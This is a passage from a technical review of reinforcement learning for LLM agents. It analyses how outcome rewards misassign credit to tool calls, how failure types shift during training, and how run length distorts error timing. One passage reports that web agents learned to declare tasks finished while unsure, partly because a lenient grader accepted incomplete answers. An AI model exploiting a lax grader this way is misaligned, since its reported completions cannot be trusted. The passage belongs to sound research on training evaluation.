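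### How outcome rewards can make steps worse

The penalties that good steps receive in failed runs can outweigh the credit they earn in successful ones. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when this happens to tool calls under a common form of GRPO. Suppose six of ten attempts at a problem succeed. Each success takes three turns, with 20 tokens of tool calls per turn, and each failure takes five turns, with 40 tokens per turn. The algorithm measures each result against an average that counts every turn equally, here 18/38, or 0.47. Each token in a successful run then gets a credit of +0.53, and each token in a failed run gets −0.47 (before a common scaling factor). The successful runs contain 360 tool-call tokens and the failed ones 800, so the total is

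360 × 0.53 − 800 × 0.47 ≈ −189.

Most of the attempts succeeded, but tool calls as a whole received negative credit. In general, their total credit is negative whenever failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. Agents also tend to retry after a failed call, which makes failed runs longer and penalizes the retries, even those that work.

In that analysis, as Qwen2.5-3B was trained on math problems, a falling share of its tool calls ran successfully, although it kept using tools about as often. Its accuracy improved at first, then dropped below that of a reference model without tools. In Zhu and colleagues' results, by contrast, success on whole tasks kept rising while the step score fell. Preventing the total credit for tool calls from going negative, together with two other changes, kept the calls more reliable and raised average accuracy by 3.6 points.

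A rising success rate can hide the problem for a while. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes an agent that acts by writing code and learns from outcome rewards. Crashes in its code were rare at first, then spread to a large share of attempts while its success rate kept climbing. The developers noticed only because they logged each type of failure separately. A small penalty for each crash, along with limits on repeated errors during practice, later helped cut the share of attempts with a crash from 69% to 14%, while the success rate rose from around 35% to 84%.

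### Rewarding single steps

Outcome rewards don't directly guide single steps, so Zhu and colleagues tried rewarding the steps too. They used GiGPO, an algorithm that gives extra credit to individual actions by comparing what followed when different attempts passed through the same state. In FrozenLake, where attempts often cross the same square, the trained model acted better than the base model both in ordinary states and after errors. In DeepCoder-MT, where two attempts rarely produce the same program and history, GiGPO brought no consistent improvement. On the more realistic tool-use tasks, having a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge each step did not reliably help either.

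Outcome-only GRPO isn't representative of all reinforcement learning. In *Dr. Kernel*, for example, crediting each attempt with the rewards of later ones produced better first attempts.

Rewarding individual steps risks making an agent worse at whole tasks. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Ant Group's Venus Team trained agents to operate phones and websites, first by rewarding each action for matching a recorded correct action. The success rate on single steps kept rising, but the success rate on whole tasks peaked and then fell. This is the reverse of what happened in DeepCoder-MT. The team attributes the decline to a reward that improves individual actions without teaching the agent to combine them, and added a later stage of training that rewards whole runs.

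The single-step score may also have been misleading, because there is often more than one good action and the score counts only the recorded one. In a hypothetical example from *GUI-Libra* (2026), an agent chooses the recorded action 20% of the time, another valid action 70% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After training, the shares are 40%, 10% and 50%. The agent now matches the recording twice as often, but its chance of choosing a valid action has fallen from 90% to 50%. The scores in FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT don't have this flaw, because they credit any move toward the goal and any program that works.

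The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes both kinds of training for an agent that operates apps. The agent kept tapping a profile-sharing icon until it ran out of steps, but stopped doing this after training on single actions. After further training on live tasks, it reopened an app to inspect its work and fixed a problem it found. The developers selected these examples, so they don't show how often either change occurred. They fit the broader pattern, in which step rewards correct particular actions and whole-run rewards encourage checking and repair.

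Rewarding the final outcome while also penalizing recurring errors turn by turn can work in a small model. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which combined the two, the single-turn error rate fell during training while the overall score rose. The tasks were mainly short and fairly easy, so this doesn't show whether the improvement would extend to the late steps of long runs.

### Does SEAL contradict these results?

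In *SEAL*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) report a large rise in correct turns during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on BFCL and used fixed rules to check whether each turn ended with the right result. They divided one training run into six periods, and the table shows three of them.

| Training steps | Correct turns | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 45.9% | 25.1% |
| 37–48 | 63.9% | 46.0% |
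| 61–72 | 69.5% | 54.1% |

This is compatible with the finding that single actions don't improve, because a turn here covers everything the agent does in response to one user request. The agent can make several tool calls in one turn, and can make a mistake and repair it within that turn.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A user asks for the price of a flight between two cities. The base model and the trained model both guess the airport codes and make the same wrong call. The base model takes the error message to mean that there is no flight. The trained model looks up the correct codes, tries again and completes the request, even though its first action was no better. The rise in correct turns could include many cases like this.

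Fixing one mistake can also change several later turns from wrong to right. The rules check the state of the whole system, so a file the agent put in the wrong place at the first request can still count against it at the third.

The figures don't come from matched states either. They describe the model's performance on its training tasks, which it had seen almost six times on average by the end. Besides an outcome reward, the training gave the agent hints about its errors and some credit for individual correct turns, which might well improve single actions.

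The improvement was uneven as well. From the first period to the last, turns that left the system in the wrong state fell by 45%, while unnecessary tool calls stayed at about 1,250 per period. If training had made every decision better, those calls should have fallen too.

### Evidence from larger models

Zhu and colleagues compared steps using a model with 4 billion parameters, and tested different turn limits on models with up to 8 billion. Results depended on the turn limit in the same way in two 8-billion-parameter models from other families, but on Terminal-Bench the gains from training at short limits were less consistent. A much stronger model might gain less from learning to recover, because it already recovers well, or it might be better at working out from a single outcome which of its steps were good.

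The mismatch between steps and whole tasks does appear in somewhat larger models. The UI-Venus family goes up to 30 billion parameters, although only about 3 billion are active at a time. *LiteGUI* (2026) tests another model of that size before and after training on recorded screens, using desktop tasks with a limit of 15 steps. The largest gain was in runs of 13 to 15 steps, where fully completed tasks doubled from 11 to 22. The length of a run doesn't show which of its steps improved. The agent may have become better at late steps or at recovery, but a better action at step 3 can also turn a long failure into a long success.

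For the strongest models, the evidence is even less direct. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tests how well phone agents recover from failures, and compares versions from the same model family with and without explicit reasoning. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.6 Terra and GUI-Owl, which were both trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that involve operating a screen. Models that had learned to reason only in other areas didn't necessarily recover better with reasoning. This fits the idea that practice in an environment teaches an agent to recover there. But the two versions can also differ in their training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning before each action.

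## After training, do the remaining failures come later?

Zhu and colleagues compared trained and untrained agents from the same states, but few other studies do this. More often, researchers sort failed runs from before and after training by what went wrong, and several report a shift toward problems at the end of a task. This could mean that late errors became more common, or only that other errors became rarer.

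The SEAL training run is an example of the second case. Hu, Wen and colleagues counted errors in six periods of 3,072 runs each. From the first period to the last, total errors fell by 36%, from 7,301 to about 4,670. Incorrect responses fell by 63% and empty ones by 30%. The number of unnecessary tool calls hardly changed, so their share of all errors grew from 17% to 27%.

Even the number of late errors per run can be misleading, because it rises when more runs reach the end of the task, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task. A real rise in late errors means that a larger share of the runs that reach the last stage fail there.

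### More wrong endings on the web

*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, a training method from Google DeepMind. It starts with a model that has already been trained to imitate recorded runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides each task into subgoals, and a second model learns to estimate from the agent's history how much of the task is done. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward for completing the task and an extra reward whenever that estimate rises. Gemma3-12B's success rate rose from 30.9% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites.

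Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the failed runs into four groups: the agent ended the run with a wrong result, got stuck repeating the same actions, made no reasonable attempt, or failed in some other way. Its labels matched human labels on 37 of the 40 runs that people also labeled. After MiRA training, stuck runs fell from about 33% to 21%, while runs that ended with a wrong result rose to about 31%.

The paper describes its failure figures sometimes as percentages of all runs and sometimes as percentages of failed runs, and the difference matters here. An earlier version, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), lists all four groups for three Gemini agents. For each agent, the four percentages and the success rate add up to between 98% and 100%, so they must be percentages of all runs. The Gemma figures almost certainly are too.

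The text gives no figure for wrong endings before training, but the other numbers limit what it can have been.

| | After imitation only | After MiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 31% | 43% |
| Got stuck midway | 33% | 21% |
| All other failures | 36% | 36% |
| Wrong endings (part of the other failures) | less than 31% | 31% |

After training, the success rate rose by as much as the share of stuck runs fell. The other failures made up 36% of runs both before and after, so the rise in wrong endings equaled the combined fall in runs that made no reasonable attempt or failed in some other way.

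Before reinforcement learning, many runs stalled at the first one or two subgoals. By the last phase of training, runs typically moved through the subgoals in order, so more of them got far enough to end the task incorrectly.

After training, 74% of runs either succeeded or ended wrongly, and 42% of those were wrong. If wrong endings made up about 22% of all runs before training, a run that reached an end was just as likely to be wrong then, and the rise in wrong endings came entirely from more runs reaching an end. A lower share before training would mean the agent became worse at ending runs correctly, and a higher share would mean it became better.

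In all three cases, training clearly did more to keep agents from getting stuck than to help them end correctly. Wrong endings made up less than 31% of runs before training, so at most half of all endings were wrong. That share fell by about a sixth at best, while the share of runs that got stuck fell by more than a third. The comparison is much the same with the lower success rates on the full set of 812 WebArena tasks (18.8% and 30.4%). Training may not have made endings any worse, however.

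Wang, Gooding and colleagues saw the rise in all the trained agents and offer two explanations. Successful endings earn a large reward, so agents learn to end runs even when they are unsure. The language model that grades runs in training also often accepts a run for reaching the right page, without checking the details of the answer. Either could make an agent worse at deciding when to stop. If the grader is the main cause, training with a stricter one should reduce wrong endings.

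But wrong endings can also rise without any training. In the earlier version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked with a checklist of subgoals that it reviewed at every step. Stuck runs fell from 48.4% to 39.9%, and wrong endings rose from 9.5% to 12.0%. The model reached an end more often but was no worse at ending a run, since about 29% of endings were wrong without the checklist and 27% with it. The GRPO-trained web agents that finished more often but still gave incomplete answers showed much the same pattern.

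An agent that ends a run with a wrong answer may have made its mistake earlier. In one task, the agent had to find a filming location of *The Chair* in Pennsylvania. At step 3, it chose the wrong link and opened the page for a 2007 film of that name instead of the television series. It then took information from that page and ended the run with the wrong answer.

The team's analyzer correctly identified step 3 in this case. But it generally places a wrong ending at the last action before the agent claims success, and a loop at the step where the loop began. If failures shifted from loops to wrong endings, errors would therefore appear to come later even if agents were still going wrong at the same steps.

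### Failed runs can end sooner or later

Li, Cao and colleagues trained an agent on simulated airline customer service using RTPO, a method that trains on the last turn first, and tested it at intervals. During training, wrong endings became more common, while failed runs became much shorter.

| Training step | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 15.6% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 40.6% |

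Over the same period, the average length of a failed run fell from 13.3 turns to 2.8. The share of runs that never reached a proper ending fell from 37.5% at step 10 to zero at step 50. Increasingly, the remaining failures were runs that ended quickly and wrongly. So the agent was failing at a later stage, the decision to finish, but after fewer turns.

The team thinks success may have dropped after step 40 because training went on too long on a small set of tasks. The percentages fit 32 runs at each point, so the drop would be from 18 successes to 13, which could easily be chance. The length of failed runs changed much more, but many failed runs early in training were long only because nothing stopped them before the limit. Length measures when a run ended, so the agent may have been making its first mistake at turn 2 all along.

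Failed runs in *EmbodyAgent* changed in the opposite direction. The agent controls a simulated robot arm by writing short programs, and each run is limited to 2,000 movement steps and 150 calls to the model. After imitation but before reinforcement learning, 86 of 100 test runs failed, 85 of them because they ran out of movement steps. The median run used 36 calls. After reinforcement learning, the median run used only 11 calls, but 13 of the 16 failed runs used all 150.

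The typical failed run ended at around the 36th call before reinforcement learning and at the 150th afterward. Failed runs ended later because they hit a different limit. In successful runs, the agent had learned to put more movements into each program, but the few runs that still failed ran out of calls before they ran out of movement steps. The results don't show when those runs first went wrong.

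### A temporary wave of crashes

The crashes in *EmbodyAgent* are a clear case of an error becoming more common during training. The developers tested the agent on the same 100 starting positions after every round, so changes in the number of crashes can't come from a different mix of tasks.

From round 11 to round 20, fewer than five test runs in 100 had a crash in the agent's code. The number began to climb at round 21 and stayed between 63 and 69 from round 24 to round 32. After round 26, the crashes reduced the success rate from 40% to 34%. By round 64, they had mostly stopped.

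The developers traced the rise to crashes staying in the agent's history. When a program crashed, its error message became part of the model's input for the next turn, and more crashing code tended to follow. Some of these runs eventually succeeded, and training then credited everything the agent had written in them, including the programs that crashed. The penalty for crashes and the limit on repeated errors were in place from the start, but they took more than ten rounds to bring the number back down.

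The crash rate did rise during training, but the rise was temporary. It probably affected later turns more than early ones, since one crash made another more likely, but the developers didn't record at which turn the crashes happened. Comparing the untrained agent with the agent at round 30 would suggest that training had caused a large increase in crashes, while a comparison with round 64 would show a much smaller problem. The evidence comes from a single training run, so another run might have no such increase or a longer one.

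### When the kinds of failure change

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied how an agent's failures change during training. They trained the agent together with a critic, a second model that reads an attempt and writes advice for the next one. To see whether the critic needed to keep learning, they ran versions of the agent from early, middle and late in training on the same test tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the cause of each failure, and the team plotted the descriptions so that similar ones lay close together.

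The most common causes of failure changed substantially between phases in a simulated online shop and an information-search task. They changed less in household tasks and science experiments, where some errors persisted throughout training.

The critic's advice also became more specific. In the shop, general guidance fell from 62% to 9% of its comments, and comments about a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%. In the examples the team read, early agents had trouble using the environment at all, while later ones planned badly or made subtler reasoning mistakes.

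But the critic was also learning, so its advice might have become more specific even if the agent's errors had stayed the same. Freezing the critic lowered the agent's score from 90.0 to 83.6 in the shop and from 82.9 to 68.6 in the science experiments. The drop fits the idea that old advice stops matching new failures, but a critic that stops learning may simply give worse advice.

Failures can shift toward later stages even when training reduces every risk by the same proportion. Suppose that 80% of runs fail because the agent can't use the environment, and 40% of the remaining runs fail because of bad planning. Out of 100 runs, 80 fail at the first stage and 8 at the second. If training cuts both risks to a quarter of what they were, 20 runs fail at the first stage and 10% of the other 80, or 8 runs, fail at the second. Bad planning now causes 29% of failures, up from 9%.

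Planning errors have grown from 9% of failures to 29%, although their number hasn't changed and a run that reaches the planning stage is four times less likely to fail there. An annotator who read only the failed runs would see a shift from basic errors to planning errors and could easily mistake it for a new weakness. The results from the shop and the other environments fit this kind of uniform improvement, but they also fit a fall in basic errors alone.

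*Learning to Refine* (2025) reports a similar shift for an agent that writes database queries. An untrained model given only one attempt wrote no query, or one that wouldn't run, in 57% of its failures. After reinforcement learning, such failures almost disappeared, and wrong logic accounted for 72.5% of the remaining failures. Some of the logic errors were probably there before training, but hidden by syntax errors that kept the queries from running. The trained agent could also revise its queries over several turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

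### Where the first error falls in a chain of reasoning

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the position of the first error directly, but in written chains of reasoning rather than in agents with tools. The researchers invented biographies and wrote questions that each required linking two to five facts. One question, for example, asked for the occupation of the business partner of a publication's chief editor. The model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, had to recall some facts from its training and find the others in the prompt.

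They prepared two versions of the model. One was trained to recall facts and to read them from a prompt as separate skills, while the other was trained directly on questions that mixed the two. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on mixed questions, using an outcome reward. The table shows the average position of the first error, as a percentage of the reasoning path, and how often that error involved a fact from the prompt.

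| | First error before RL | First error after RL | Prompt errors before RL | Prompt errors after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced separate skills | 18.5% | 71.8% | 86% | 30% |
| Practiced mixed questions | 54.5% | 45.0% | 90% | 86% |

Reinforcement learning doesn't always push the first error later, even on the same kind of question. After practice on separate skills, it moved the first error from near the beginning of the path to near the end, usually the last fact, but after practice on mixed questions it moved the first error slightly earlier.

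These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, so the shift can't come from easier questions dropping out of the comparison. But this restriction creates another problem. Since every answer in the comparison is wrong, a chain that no longer goes wrong on a fact from the prompt has to go wrong on a remembered one.

Suppose the model misreads the first fact in a question and has never properly memorized the last one. Before reinforcement learning, its first error comes at the start. If it learns to read the first fact correctly, its first error moves to the end, even though its memory is no worse. The results are therefore good evidence that reading errors became rarer, but they don't show that memory errors became more common.

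The exact positions are also hard to interpret. If an error in the first of five steps counts as 20% of the way through, no group of these questions could average below 20%, yet one averages 18.5%. If the first step counts as 0%, the average of 54.5% is impossible, because 62% of the errors in that group came at the first step. The direction of the shift is probably more reliable than its size. The direction also agrees with the change from prompt errors to memory errors.

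### When runs get shorter

Training can change an error's relative position in a run just by making runs longer or shorter. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model's reward was the share of required checks its work passed, or zero if it broke something that had worked before.

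On DeepSWE, where agents add new features to existing software projects, the success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and the median run length fell from 150 steps to 98. On Terminal-Bench 3, a set of hard command-line tasks, the median run length fell from 102 steps to 78.

How training changes the timing of a failure depends on which steps the agent no longer takes. Suppose that before training the agent makes a mistake at step 60 of a 150-step run. After training it makes the same mistake, but the run takes only 98 steps.

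| Where the agent saves 52 steps | Step of the mistake | Position in the run |
|---|---|---|
| No steps saved (before training) | 60 | 40% |
| All after the mistake | 60 | 61% |
| Evenly throughout the run | 39 | 40% |
| All before the mistake | 8 | 8% |

If the agent gives up useless repairs sooner, the run gets shorter, so a mistake that still happens at step 60 appears to move from the first half of the run to the second. If the agent instead explores the project less before it starts work, the same mistake appears to move almost to the beginning. A study that reported only how far through the run each mistake happened could therefore find a shift in either direction even if the agent made the same mistakes.

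Mehta and colleagues report medians for successful and failed runs combined, so failed runs may have shortened by a different amount or not at all. If successful runs are usually shorter, a higher success rate alone would lower the median.

Of the untrained model's 83 failures on DeepSWE, 59% passed at least four fifths of the tests for the new feature, and the median failure passed 86%. In one task with 20 requirements, the model wrote two functions in the wrong place in the code. It passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the 16 that used those functions.

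In near-misses like this, the work was almost complete, but the mistake may have come early. The model may have written the two functions near the start and never compared them with the instructions. In another task, the model treated a two-dimensional physics problem as effectively one-dimensional. It then tested its program against data based on the same assumption, so its final check couldn't reveal this mistake. The trained model built a proper two-dimensional test and found a fault before it submitted its work.

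Better checking at the end of a run can therefore catch mistakes made at the beginning. But these examples come from tasks that the model failed before training and solved afterward, so they don't show when the trained model goes wrong in the tasks it still fails.

### Comparing different models

Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret than comparisons of one model before and after training, because different models usually differ in size, data and several kinds of training. The earlier MiRA paper includes a small comparison of two models from the same generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

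| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 20.6% | 23.0% |
| Got stuck midway | 45.1% | 48.4% |
| Ended with a wrong result | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Made no reasonable attempt | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Failed in another way | 10.4% | 11.1% |

The larger model failed to make a reasonable attempt less often, and it got stuck slightly more often. The first category includes runs that go wrong at the first action, so we would expect this pattern if more of the larger model's runs got past the start and then met the same difficulties in the middle. But the percentages seem to come from only 164 runs for Flash and 126 for Pro, and all of the differences are small enough to be chance.

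METR's success curves show no sign that newer generations of frontier models make late errors more often in the runs that get that far. But the curves are based only on whether each run passed or failed, so a larger fall in errors at earlier steps could hide a rise at the last steps.
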